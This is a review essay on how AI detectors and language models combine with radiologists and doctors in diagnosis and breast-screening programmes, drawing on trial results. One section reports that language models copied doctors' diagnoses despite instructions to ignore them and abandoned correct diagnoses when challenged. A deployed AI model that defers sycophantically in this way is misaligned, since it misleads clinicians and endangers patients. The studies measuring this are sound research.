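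The products may have performed somewhat better than these results suggest, because the reference standard came mainly from final clinical reports, which can omit real findings.

The added confidence also matters because, with some products, radiologists asked senior colleagues for help less often. A department might count the software as an extra reader while losing a human one. If the radiologist and the software both miss a finding, and the radiologist feels confident because the software marked nothing, the senior colleague will not see the case.

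### When a language model gives wrong advice

A language model can give reasons with its answer, which the doctor can check but which may also make a mistake more persuasive. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases.

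Participants could ignore the advice, but about 70% in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician. Those offered flawed advice scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the other group. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76% of cases in the group offered flawed advice and 91% in the other group.

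These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the planted errors affected only the other three, the drop on those was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the difference may have arisen because correct advice helped one group rather than because flawed advice harmed the other. Still, the result shows that training physicians and letting them choose whether to consult the AI were not enough to protect them from its mistakes.

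### When the model has read the doctor's answer

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) studied how doctors and an AI model influence each other. Seventy American doctors worked on written cases with a version of GPT-4 that had instructions for collaborating on a diagnosis. One group saw the model's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, then pasted their answers into the system with the case. The model had instructions to disregard the doctor's answer while making its own analysis.

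It often failed to do so. In a sample of 58 cases that the researchers examined afterwards, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second and in 3% when it answered first. It repeated all the doctor's recommended next steps in 52% of cases when it answered second and in 24% when it answered first. The samples contained the same mix of cases, so differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain these gaps.

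The model was supposed to offer five diagnoses. If three repeat the doctor's own, only two are left for possibilities the doctor had not considered. The doctor may also become more confident after seeing those three in what appears to be an independent analysis. The repetition is not necessarily an error, since the doctor's diagnoses may be right.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 difficult published cases to 21 configurations of eight language models, first alone and then with a clinician's list of diagnoses that left out the correct one. After seeing the list, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average, missing it in some cases they could have solved without the list. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro was almost unaffected.

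When the list did contain the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 points more often. Some of this gain may come from better reasoning, but a model could also achieve it by copying the list, which would give the doctor no new information.

After each model had chosen a diagnosis, the researchers also argued for a different one. If the model was wrong, they argued for the correct diagnosis, and if it was right, they argued for a plausible but incorrect one.

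| Model | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |

GPT-4o changed its diagnosis when challenged, almost regardless of who was right, so its agreement after a discussion is weak evidence that the diagnosis is correct. GPT-5 with extended reasoning kept more of its correct diagnoses but also rejected most corrections. Newer models have since replaced both.

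When Lopez and colleagues added a statement that the clinician was not confident in the reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash copied the misleading list less and recovered the accuracy they had lost to it. But doctors who have overlooked a diagnosis often feel no doubt, so they would have no reason to add such a warning. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting an easily swayed model's answer before giving it the doctor's.

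### Who should answer first

For software that marks images, most of the evidence favours letting the person search first. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compared marks shown from the start with marks shown only after participants had searched a mammogram and answered. People who searched first missed fewer cancers overall, without raising more false alarms. But they missed more of the cancers that the computer had marked correctly (11%, against 6% when the marks were shown from the start), so the benefit came from cases in which its marks were wrong. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* also concludes from earlier work that relying on marks does the most harm when they appear at the start.

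Some researchers worry that readers will search carelessly if they know the computer will check afterwards. People do sometimes rely on a later check, as the English pathologist did when he or she waited for the prostate software before deciding on a special stain. But in the mammogram experiment, any such effect was too small to cancel the benefit of searching first. Participants also did better when the marks always appeared after their search than when they could choose whether to see them.

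Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study by Xu and colleagues in which nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with help from a language model. Physicians deferred to the model more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, especially if it came with an explanation. Their accuracy held up when the advice was wrong, unlike that of laypeople, so deference does not always lead to a mistake.

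The trial by Everett and colleagues seems to show the opposite. Doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 85% overall and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. But the model alone scored 87% and doctors without AI scored 75%, so following the model was usually a good strategy. It would be a poor strategy for a radiologist looking at a cancer the software has missed. The doctors who answered first also received advice that partly repeated their own ideas, which may have made it less useful.

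Independent reading is the best way to preserve what each reader finds alone. If the AI is an image detector, the hospital only needs to hide its marks until the radiologist has finished. For a language model, the hospital also needs to keep the doctor's answer out of the model's input, because telling the model to ignore it did not work reliably. The radiologist can then review the AI's output and add anything they overlooked. The system should also keep the original reading, so that a cancer only the radiologist found stays on record even if they withdraw it because the AI did not report it.

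## Reading order and arbitration in screening programmes

When a radiologist and an AI program read a mammogram independently, either can find a cancer that the other missed. The woman benefits only if the screening programme calls her back, which depends on who else looks at the case and whose opinion they trust. Programmes that use AI mostly use one or more of four alternatives to the traditional pair of radiologists.

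| Design | Shared misses it can remove | Shared misses it leaves | Shared misses it may create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | None beyond ordinary double reading | Cancers both overlook | Copied all-clears, if the second reader sees the first decision |
| One radiologist and an independent AI | Cancers two radiologists would miss but AI flags | Cancers the radiologist and AI both miss | Cancers only the second radiologist would have found |
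| Two radiologists and an independent AI | The same, without giving up a radiologist | Cancers all three miss | Few, if the AI's result stays hidden during reading |
| AI triage to one or two radiologists | None by itself | Cancers that every assigned reader misses | Low-scored cancers that the absent second radiologist would have found |
| AI marks shown during reading | Cancers both radiologists would overlook but AI marks | Unmarked cancers that both overlook | Unmarked cancers that a radiologist would have found unaided |

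### Replacing a radiologist or adding a third reader

Much of the early evidence came from simulations on old mammograms. Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, combined an AI program's decisions with those of the original first readers on 275,900 mammograms from the United Kingdom and Hungary, taken on four manufacturers' machines. In the British data, the simulated pair had a sensitivity of 83.9%, compared with 86.1% for two people, a difference within the margin the researchers had set. They estimated that AI could cut human workload by 30% to 45%.

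However, this simulation could not have shown AI finding additional cancers. When the AI flagged a mammogram that the first reader had cleared, the researchers used the original arbitration decision. If there had been no arbitration, they used the second reader's decision, which was also an all-clear. A cancer that both human readers had missed therefore still counted as missed, even if the AI flagged it.

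*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports what happened when radiologists followed up an AI reader's flags in ScreenTrustCAD, a study of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI program read every mammogram without seeing one another's results. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed the case, with the AI's scores and marks available, and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then work out what each combination of readers would have found.

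| Readers | Cases sent to discussion | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

The AI flagged 19 of the cancers that both radiologists missed, and it marked the right place in all 19. Only the second radiologist flagged another 8. Replacing that radiologist with AI therefore means that 19 more cancers are flagged and 8 are newly missed, a net gain of 11, or 4%. Keeping all three readers flags those 8 as well, but sends 46% more cases to discussion than ordinary double reading.

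The cancers gained and lost may also differ in kind. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) used a similar three-reader design for 15,356 women in Germany. The AI alone flagged 10 of the 115 cancers, and it missed 13 that radiologists found. Nine of those 10 were invasive, all of a relatively low-risk type. The 13 missed cancers included four triple-negative cancers, which are more aggressive. Replacing one radiologist with AI would have gained the 10 cancers but lost four or five others. These numbers are too small to establish a pattern, but they show why a programme should compare the types of cancer gained and lost as well as the numbers.

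A programme can also use AI after the human readers have finished. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, tested this in the GEMINI study of 10,889 women in the Grampian region of Scotland. The readers and arbitrators made their decisions without seeing the AI's results. The AI flagged 1,345 women whom they had not recalled. Human reviewers re-examined these women's mammograms, recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine screening. Four of the 11 had already gone to arbitration, so at least one reader had probably flagged them, but both readers had missed the other seven.

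In one of the time-saving workflows the same researchers simulated, the second person reads a mammogram only if the first reader or the AI flags it. At one AI setting, this would have cut reading work by 37% without missing any cancer that routine screening found. Adding the extra review of AI flags would have increased detection by 10.4% while still saving up to 31% of the work. These savings assume that the first reader would be just as careful knowing that a second person might never look. The results also exclude about one in ten examinations, which the AI could not read.

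### Triage, alerts and marks

The Swedish MASAI trial tested triage and marks together. It has the strongest design of these studies because it randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to the two kinds of reading. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists also saw marks on suspicious areas. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

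Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI group had 29% more cancers detected at screening and 44% less reading work than the group without AI. A reduction that large implies that roughly nine in ten mammograms had only one human reader. The final results appeared in January 2026, after two years of follow-up. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, with a specificity of 98.5% in both groups.

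The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which is compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. This met the trial's goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20%. The trial does not separate the effects of triage and marks. One plausible explanation for the result is that the marks recovered at least as many cancers as the programme lost by removing most second readings.

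Triage becomes riskier if nobody reads the low-scoring mammograms. Hovda and colleagues used Norwegian records of 5,977 cancers found at screening to estimate how many would be missed. If software had cleared the lowest-scoring half of all examinations, the programme would have missed 21 of these cancers. Clearing 70% would have missed 107, and clearing 90% would have missed 423. Of the 107, 12 were fairly conspicuous, since both radiologists had given them at least an intermediate suspicion score.

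Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied a system that kept two human readers. Their study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. The software tagged more than half of all mammograms as normal before anyone read them. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

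With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled 37.4 women per 1,000, compared with 38.3. The AI's alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. But an alert could appear after only one radiologist had judged the images normal, so the other radiologist might have caught some of them.

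Radiologists in PRAIM chose whether to use the AI software for each mammogram, so the study was not randomised. Some used it for mammograms tagged normal and switched to their usual software for the rest. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but the result is less reliable than MASAI's. If both radiologists see the normal tag, it may also lead them to miss the same cancers. Radiologists using the software found 20 cancers in mammograms tagged normal, but nobody yet knows how many they missed.

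Marks and scores shown during reading may also make radiologists more reluctant to flag anything. In an experiment with 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, AI support lowered radiologists' sensitivity from 84% to 78% and raised their specificity from 67% to 85% (Taib and colleagues, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*). PRAIM's safety net avoids this problem for suspicious mammograms by showing its marks only after the radiologist has decided.

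### Why more detected cancers can be misleading

A programme can detect more cancers at screening without greatly reducing the number diagnosed between screening rounds. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, screening in MASAI found 338 cancers in the AI group, 76 more than the 262 in the other group. But the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). Some of the other 65 extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round. Others might never have caused symptoms, and part of the difference may be chance.

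The same question applies to PRAIM. The extra cancers amounted to one per 1,000 women, and about 60% of them were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that does not always become invasive. Finding it can prevent a dangerous cancer later but can also lead to unnecessary treatment.

Sensitivity has a similar weakness, because each extra cancer found at screening raises it even if no interval cancer is prevented. In MASAI, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI (338 of 420 cancers) and 73.8% without (262 of 355). If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group (93), its sensitivity would have been 78.4% (338 of 431). About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the additional detections.

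Interval cancers are a better test because they are cancers that the whole arrangement missed and that soon became apparent. The types of interval cancer in MASAI are encouraging. There were 75 invasive cancers with AI and 89 without, and 43 of the more aggressive types with AI and 59 without. But Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the trial was not large enough to show that AI reduces interval cancers. By the usual formula, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000.

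Since most interval cancers were not visible at screening, even an excellent second reader could reduce their number only modestly. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, found visible signs in 37 of 119 Swiss cases, so detecting half of those 37 would have cut the total by about 16%. Interval cancer counts also exclude cancers that both readers missed but that grew slowly enough to be found at the next screening round.

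The other studies do not yet provide this test. ScreenTrustCAD cannot compare interval cancers between combinations of readers, because every woman had all three readings and any flag led to a discussion. PRAIM and GEMINI had not reported interval cancers when they published their detection results. A larger NHS trial called EDITH will compare several AI tools at 30 sites, according to *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload*.

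An interval cancer count also does not show where the reading arrangement failed, because it combines cancers that every reader overlooked with those that the AI flagged and a panel dismissed.

### Cancers that arbitration dismisses

Even without AI, arbitration dismisses some real cancers along with the false alarms. In the Danish programme described in *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, arbitrators recognised 91% of the cancers that reached them and dismissed the rest.

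The losses can be much larger for cancers that AI flags. Two linked NHS studies from March 2026 show this by testing the same Google program before and after arbitration. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested it on old mammograms from 115,973 women. Before arbitration, replacing the second reader with AI would have flagged 231 cancers that two human readers missed, but missed 40 that they found.

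Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) included human arbitration in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They used mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres and followed each centre's rules on which cases needed arbitration. Working in pairs, 22 experienced readers arbitrated 8,732 cases. These readers saw the earlier human decisions on paper and the AI's marks on the images. The researchers knew which women had later developed cancer.

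| Cancers, by when they were diagnosed | Two people: flagged | Two people: kept after arbitration | One person and AI: flagged | One person and AI: kept after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At that screening (352) | 100% | 93% | 99% | 92% |
| Before the next screening (136) | 15% | 6% | 32% | 9% |
| At the next screening (235) | 13% | 6% | 34% | 8% |

Before arbitration, a human reader paired with AI had flagged 44 of the 136 interval cancers, while two human readers had flagged 21. After arbitration, these figures fell to 12 and 8, reducing the AI pairing's advantage from 23 cancers to 4. Warren and colleagues conclude that using AI as the second reader did not lead to earlier detection.

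The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it, including 28 with interval cancers and 52 whose cancers appeared at the next screening. Based on its published sensitivity, the AI had flagged about 37 women in the first of these two groups and 68 in the second, so the arbitrators dismissed roughly three-quarters of its correct flags in each. They also dismissed 74% of its flags on women without cancer, so a correct flag for these later cancers was about as likely to be overruled as a false alarm. Some of the flags came from both readers, because one centre also arbitrated cases that both wanted to recall.

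Not all of these dismissals were mistakes by the arbitrators. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those the AI had marked only the wrong place. In the other 48 it had marked at least one cancer correctly, though often with marks elsewhere too. The overruled cases averaged 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. The extra marks may have made the correct one less convincing.

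Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, and in about two-thirds of those cases the arbitrators said that these had changed their decision. The AI program did not examine earlier images. In GEMINI, reviewers gave "no notable change" since the last mammogram as the reason for 54% of their dismissals. A spot that has not changed for three years is usually harmless, but a slow-growing cancer can also look unchanged over that time.

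ScreenTrustCAD provides evidence that panels also give a flag less weight because it comes from AI. Its totals can be used to compare cases that only the second radiologist flagged with cases that only the AI flagged.

| Only reader to flag the case | Cases | Women recalled by the panel | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second radiologist | 1,030 | 160 (16%) | 8 (5%) |
| AI | 1,898 | 87 (5%) | 19 (22%) |

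The panel recalled women less than a third as often when only the AI had flagged them, yet those it did recall were four times as likely to have cancer. This suggests that the panel required stronger evidence to act on a flag from the AI. Dembrower and colleagues think that knowing two colleagues had passed a mammogram made the panel more likely to dismiss it. However, the panel could also see the AI's scores and may have used them to pick out the most suspicious cases. Only follow-up of the 1,811 dismissed cases can show how many cancers the panel missed.

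Panels have good reason to be sceptical, because very few flags that only the AI raises turn out to be cancer. About 1% of them led to a cancer diagnosis in ScreenTrustCAD, and 0.8% did in GEMINI. The figure for PRAIM's alerts was 9%, partly because the software issued them only for the most suspicious 1.5% of mammograms and partly because only one radiologist needed to have passed the case. Panels may take fewer, more reliable flags more seriously, but a stricter threshold also means that the AI misses more cancers.

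### From 1,000 cancers to 799

Shared misses and arbitration both limit how many cancers a pair of readers can detect. Suppose that 1,000 women have cancer, and that the radiologist misses 270 of the cancers and the AI misses 250, including 150 that both miss.

| | Cancers | Dismissed in arbitration | Recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag it | 630 | 0 | 630 |
| Only the AI flags it | 120 | 36 (30%) | 84 |
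| Only the radiologist flags it | 100 | 15 (15%) | 85 |
| Neither flags it | 150 | – | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 51 | 799 |

If every flag led to a recall, the programme would find 850 cancers. Arbitration reduces this to 799. The radiologist alone would have found 730, so the AI's contribution falls from 120 cancers to 69. Of the 201 cancers the programme misses, a quarter were flagged by one of the readers.

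The result depends heavily on how the panel treats the AI's flags. If the panel dismissed 76% of the cancers that only the AI flagged, about the rate for later cancers in the London study, the programme would find only about 744 cancers. That rate is probably too high for cancers overall, because the London arbitrators kept most of those that the original readers had also found. If the panel dismissed more than 87.5% of the cancers that only the AI flagged, the pair would find fewer cancers than the radiologist working alone with every flag leading to a recall.

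Better arbitration can therefore increase detection as much as a better AI program. If the panel dismissed 15% of these cancers instead of 30%, 18 more would be detected. With the panel unchanged, the AI would have to flag about 26 of the 150 shared misses to achieve the same gain, because the panel would dismiss some of those too.

### Choices at each step

At least one person should record a decision before seeing the AI's result, so the screening programme may have to hide that result for days. When Kelly and colleagues installed the Google program at two NHS services, it typically produced a result in 18 minutes, while the first human reading came about two days later.

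With triage, the software has to run first, but the programme can use its score to assign one or two readers without showing it to the radiologist. Hiding the score may save less time than showing it. In PRAIM, radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on a mammogram tagged normal and 30 seconds on one without a tag or alert, though the tagged ones were probably also easier to read.

If there are two human readers, each should also work without seeing the other's decision. It is less clear what the arbitrators should see. They need the location of every suspicious spot, but the programme could show all marks in the same style, without revealing whether a person or the AI made them. That would prevent arbitrators from discounting a flag merely because it came from the AI, but it would also prevent them from using what they know about the AI's typical errors, such as marking harmless calcium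 deposits. None of these studies tested the idea. As a compromise, arbitrators could record an opinion before learning who had flagged the case.

The arbitrator should preferably be someone who has not already read the mammogram as normal. In PRAIM, the safety net instead prompted the same radiologist to reconsider, and radiologists rejected 52% of the alerts. The study did not test whether a colleague would have accepted more of them. Using more arbitrators reduces the amount of work saved. In GEMINI's main simulation, the programme would save 31% of its reading work with one arbitrator per case, 25% with two and 19% with three.

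Arbitrators also need a manageable number of cases. At one London centre, replacing the second reader with AI raised the number of arbitrations from 891 to 2,158. At the other, which already arbitrated every recall, it rose from 2,558 to 3,125. Total reading time still fell by an estimated 36% and 44% respectively, but arbitration often requires the most experienced staff. Thresholds set on old images can make the problem worse. At the two services where Kelly and colleagues installed the program, it initially flagged 11% and 12% of women, more than twice as many as the first readers did. The researchers had to adjust it.

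Warren and colleagues suggest several ways to help arbitrators judge the AI's flags. The software could label the type of suspected abnormality, display a confidence level, compare the image with earlier ones and produce fewer false marks. Arbitrators could also receive regular feedback on which of the flags they dismissed later proved to be cancer.

The programme also has to decide what to do when the AI gives an examination a high suspicion score but the readers decide against recall. Usually the woman waits two or three years for her next invitation. Norwegian data suggest that this is too long for some women. Hovda and colleagues looked at the 1% of examinations that the software scored as most suspicious. They excluded the cancers found at screening, which left about 6,400 examinations. Of these, 147 preceded an interval cancer, which is about 1 in 43, or 13 times the average rate. Radiologists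 had flagged 51 of the 147, but the consensus meeting dismissed 30 of them.

Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study Shows Elevated Future Breast Cancer Risk*, describes a similar pattern among 82,899 Korean women. Women whom the radiologist cleared but the AI flagged were 2.3 times as likely to develop breast cancer within five years as women whom both cleared. Most of these women were in their forties or younger and had dense breasts, so the figure may not apply to other screening programmes. Some of the added risk may also reflect cancers that developed later rather than ones already visible.

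For examinations with the highest AI scores, a programme could skip arbitration and recall the woman directly, or it could offer an ultrasound, an MRI scan or a mammogram sooner than scheduled if the panel decides against recall. At the Norwegian 1% threshold, the second option would apply to at most about 6 in every 1,000 examinations. Most of these women would not have cancer, and some of the interval cancers would still be invisible, so a programme should test the policy before adopting it. In the meantime, it can record the location and score of every dismissed flag so that staff reviewing interval cancers can check whether the AI had marked the right place.

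## Widening what the second reader looks for

If a hospital asks both readers of a chest CT only about nodules and neither reports a breast mass, changing the reading order or adding an arbitrator will not recover it. At least one reader needs to be asked about other findings. A human reader could use a checklist or read the scan without the request form. An AI reader could be software that covers more findings, or a program that checks the finished report against the image.

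### Asking "anything else?"

The simplest measure is to remind readers that other findings matter, but laboratory evidence suggests that this does little. Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe (2020), in *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog*, tested it on people without medical training. Twelve observers memorised three particular pictures, such as one specific mug, and three categories, such as "animals". They then searched displays of 4 to 12 objects for any of the six. The pictures stood in for the clinical question and the categories for findings outside it. The test favours the reminder, because the observers knew exactly which categories counted.

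Observers still missed about 30% of the category objects. Showing them an example in a red box after every ten displays made no difference. A second group, which had only one picture and one category to remember, missed 26%. Observers recognised 98% of the category objects in the red boxes, so forgetting did not explain the misses.

The researchers then split the task into two questions, asking first about the pictures and then about the categories. Observers missed 35% of the category objects. They spent a little over two seconds on the first question and about one second on the second, so they had done most of their searching before the second question appeared. A radiologist who answers the request and then fills in a box for other findings might also do most of the searching before reaching the box.

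Only a full checklist helped. When observers had to click yes or no for each of the six targets, they missed about 18% of the category objects, but they took 8.5 seconds per display instead of roughly three. Some of the improvement may have come from showing category objects more often, in 18% of the displays in this version and 10% in the others, since people miss fewer of the things they see more often. A checklist for a real chest or abdomen would also need far more than six entries, and Nartker and colleagues expect that clinicians would refuse to complete it.

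### Checklists for radiologists

Radiologists have tried checklists on chest X-rays, with disappointing results. Readers who described their search aloud had proved less prone to satisfaction of search. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006) suspected that these readers had made up their own checklist, so in *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* they gave 20 new readers a printed one.

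With the checklist, adding a nodule to an X-ray no longer made readers worse at detecting its other abnormalities. But their accuracy in detecting those abnormalities was low to begin with, averaging 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the readers who had talked aloud. Berbaum and colleagues concluded that their results did not support recommending a checklist. The experiment had no group reading in the ordinary way, so it does not show that using the checklist was worse than using none. Eighteen of the 20 radiologists found the checklist tedious and time-consuming, according to AuntMinnie's *A checklist*.

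These readers had to turn away from the image to use the list. The later experiment avoided this problem with a spoken checklist, but its readers were still reluctant to report other abnormalities when a nodule was present. A checklist covers where to look, so it may do little for a radiologist who has seen something and hesitates to report it.

Beginners gain more from checklists than experienced radiologists do. Kok, Abed and Robben (2017), in *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, gave 40 students 18 chest X-rays, and gave half of the students a checklist of anatomical areas, common pitfalls and commonly missed diagnoses. On X-rays with several abnormalities, students with the checklist found 50.1% of the abnormalities, compared with 41.9% for the others, a gain of about one abnormality for every four X-rays. Kok and colleagues point out that students have no automatic routine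 for reading X-rays. Following a checklist's order may interrupt the routine that an experienced radiologist already has.

None of these experiments gave readers a narrow request and then tested whether a checklist helped them notice findings outside it. The closest evidence is the breast-mass experiment, in which only 3% of radiologists missed the mass when "a breast mass" was one of the possible answers. This suggests that naming a few dangerous findings may work better than prescribing a search order, but those radiologists also had not been searching for nodules beforehand, which may have made the mass easier to notice.

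A hospital could also give its second reader a copy of the scan with the reported nodules blanked out. Adamo and colleagues describe laboratory searches in which people missed fewer second targets when they saw the same display again later without the first target. Hiding the nodules might counter satisfaction of search, but the second reader would still need to be asked a wider question, and no one has yet tried the idea on medical images.

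### Reading without the request form

If a reader never sees the request for an image, it can't narrow what they look for. Some clinicians told Nartker's team that they first look at an image with no task in mind, and only then read why the doctor ordered it. The drawback is that the request also helps radiologists find things.

Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, reviewed 20 studies of what radiologists gain from clinical information. One study compared the two orders directly by having nine readers examine 64 X-rays of children's chests and abdomens under three conditions.

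| When the readers received the patient's history | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before looking at the X-ray | 0.745 |
| After looking at the X-ray | 0.693 |
| Never | 0.675 |

Receiving the history after a first look was not reliably better than never receiving it. A reader who looks first and opens the request later may therefore lose most of the history's benefit, perhaps because the history helps by guiding the search.

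The effect of a specific question can be much larger. In a study of neck MRI, six readers assessed the same 79 scans twice. None of their reports described the vertebral artery abnormality under study when they knew only the patient's symptoms, but all did when they were also given a question about it. In another study, radiologists gave the position of a child's feeding tube in 95% of reports when this was requested and in 4 of 13 when it was not.

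These results support adding questions more than hiding them. Giving the second reader the symptoms but not the question is not a workable compromise, because the neck MRI readers had that information and left out the artery every time.

Clinical information can also mislead. When radiologists in one study learned why each CT scan had been ordered, they changed 19 of 100 reports, mostly for the better. But in three of the five cases where the request contained wrong information, the report became less accurate. In another study, radiologists saw more signs of a lung infection on normal but ambiguous X-rays when the history suggested one. But in a third study, five readers of 247 chest X-rays did equally well with and without the history. *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging* reports that experienced readers benefited less than a trainee, though it had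 only one trainee.

A hospital with two human readers can give the request to only one of them, so that one reader has the benefit of the history and any errors in it don't mislead the other. The reader without the request would still need an instruction, such as to report anything that requires treatment or further tests. The studies in the review measured how well individuals read, so they cannot show whether such a pair would find more than two readers who both have the request.

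### Detectors with a long list

Withholding the request makes little difference for software, since most image detectors never receive it. They are limited by the list of findings they can report. Telling a language model to reason less like a person did not work reliably in forecasting experiments, and giving an AI reader a longer list of things to check is a more direct way to make it look for different findings.

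Jones, Danaher and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of the effect of a comprehensive chest radiograph deep learning model*, tested a program that covers 124 findings on chest X-rays, 34 of which its developers prioritised for their clinical importance. Building a program this broad takes a lot of human work. Three radiologists from a pool of 120 labelled each of the 821,681 images used to train it.

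Eleven Australian radiologists used the program in their daily work for about six weeks. It was set to show its findings only after the radiologist's first reading, which is the safer order.

| | Cases | Share of 2,972 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist made a significant change to the report | 92 | 3.1% |
| Patient's treatment or care changed | 43 | 1.4% |
| Radiologist recommended further imaging | 29 | 1.0% |
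| Radiologist rejected at least one of the program's findings | 390 | 13% |

Care therefore changed for about one in every 69 X-rays, and there were about four cases with a rejected finding for each changed report. That burden is manageable, but the radiologists judged which changes were significant, and nobody checked whether the changes were correct. Jones and colleagues also belong to the group that developed the program.

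The radiologists recorded only 16 findings that the program had missed. This is weak evidence about shared misses, because the study had no reference standard to identify findings that both overlooked. A program with 124 outputs will share fewer blind spots with a radiologist than one with five, but it still cannot report a finding outside those 124.

A hospital can also add a detector for a body part that the request does not mention, as with the adrenal glands on lung scans. *Enabling earlier detection of spinal lesions in CT imaging with artificial intelligence* describes a program that found cancerous lesions in the spines of 37 patients before any report mentioned them. The lesion was plainly visible in retrospect in 25 patients, but in the other 12 the reviewing radiologist could not identify it without the program's help. The researchers had excluded 163 of the 200 flagged cases for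 reasons set in advance, so the figures do not show how many flags a department would have to examine to find each lesion.

### Comparing the finished report with the image

*Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* compared finished reports with the images for 25,104 chest X-rays at a general hospital and a cancer centre in the Netherlands.

The software flagged 5,289 of them (21%). A radiologist employed by the developer reviewed these and judged that 47 showed an important missed finding. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of the 47: 25 lung nodules or masses, 6 cases of pneumothorax and 4 areas of consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the lung. One nodule was a metastasis of ovarian cancer, on an X-ray that a radiologist had reported as normal.

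There were about 151 flags for each confirmed finding. The outside radiologist spent about three seconds on each flag and finished in under five hours, or less than nine minutes per confirmed finding. At that pace, the radiologist may have dismissed some real misses. No one else checked the 5,242 rejected flags, and the radiologist could not see the patients' earlier images.

Many of the flags came from the way radiologists word their reports. If a radiologist wrote only "known extensive disease", the program could not match that phrase to the individual nodules it had detected, so it flagged them as missing from the report. Vague wording like this appeared in 18% of a sample of flagged reports.

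They contrast their results with those of Cavallo and colleagues, who checked emergency CT scans only for unreported lung nodules larger than 6 mm.

| | Chest X-rays, seven kinds of finding | Emergency CT, nodules over 6 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 25,104 | 19,246 |
| Flags | 5,289 | 50 |
| Missed findings confirmed, or reports amended | 35 | 34 |
| Flags per success | 151 | 1.5 |

The narrow check did about as much good per examination while raising about a hundredth as many flags. Nodules are easier to identify on CT than on X-ray, and hospitals may amend a report for a finding that would not have met the X-ray study's stricter standard. Even so, the difference is large enough to show that the number of false alerts depends on how the check is designed.

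All 35 confirmed findings were of kinds the software could already detect. The comparison misses any other kind of finding. It also misses findings that the radiologist described but wrongly called harmless, because the report and the image then appear to agree.

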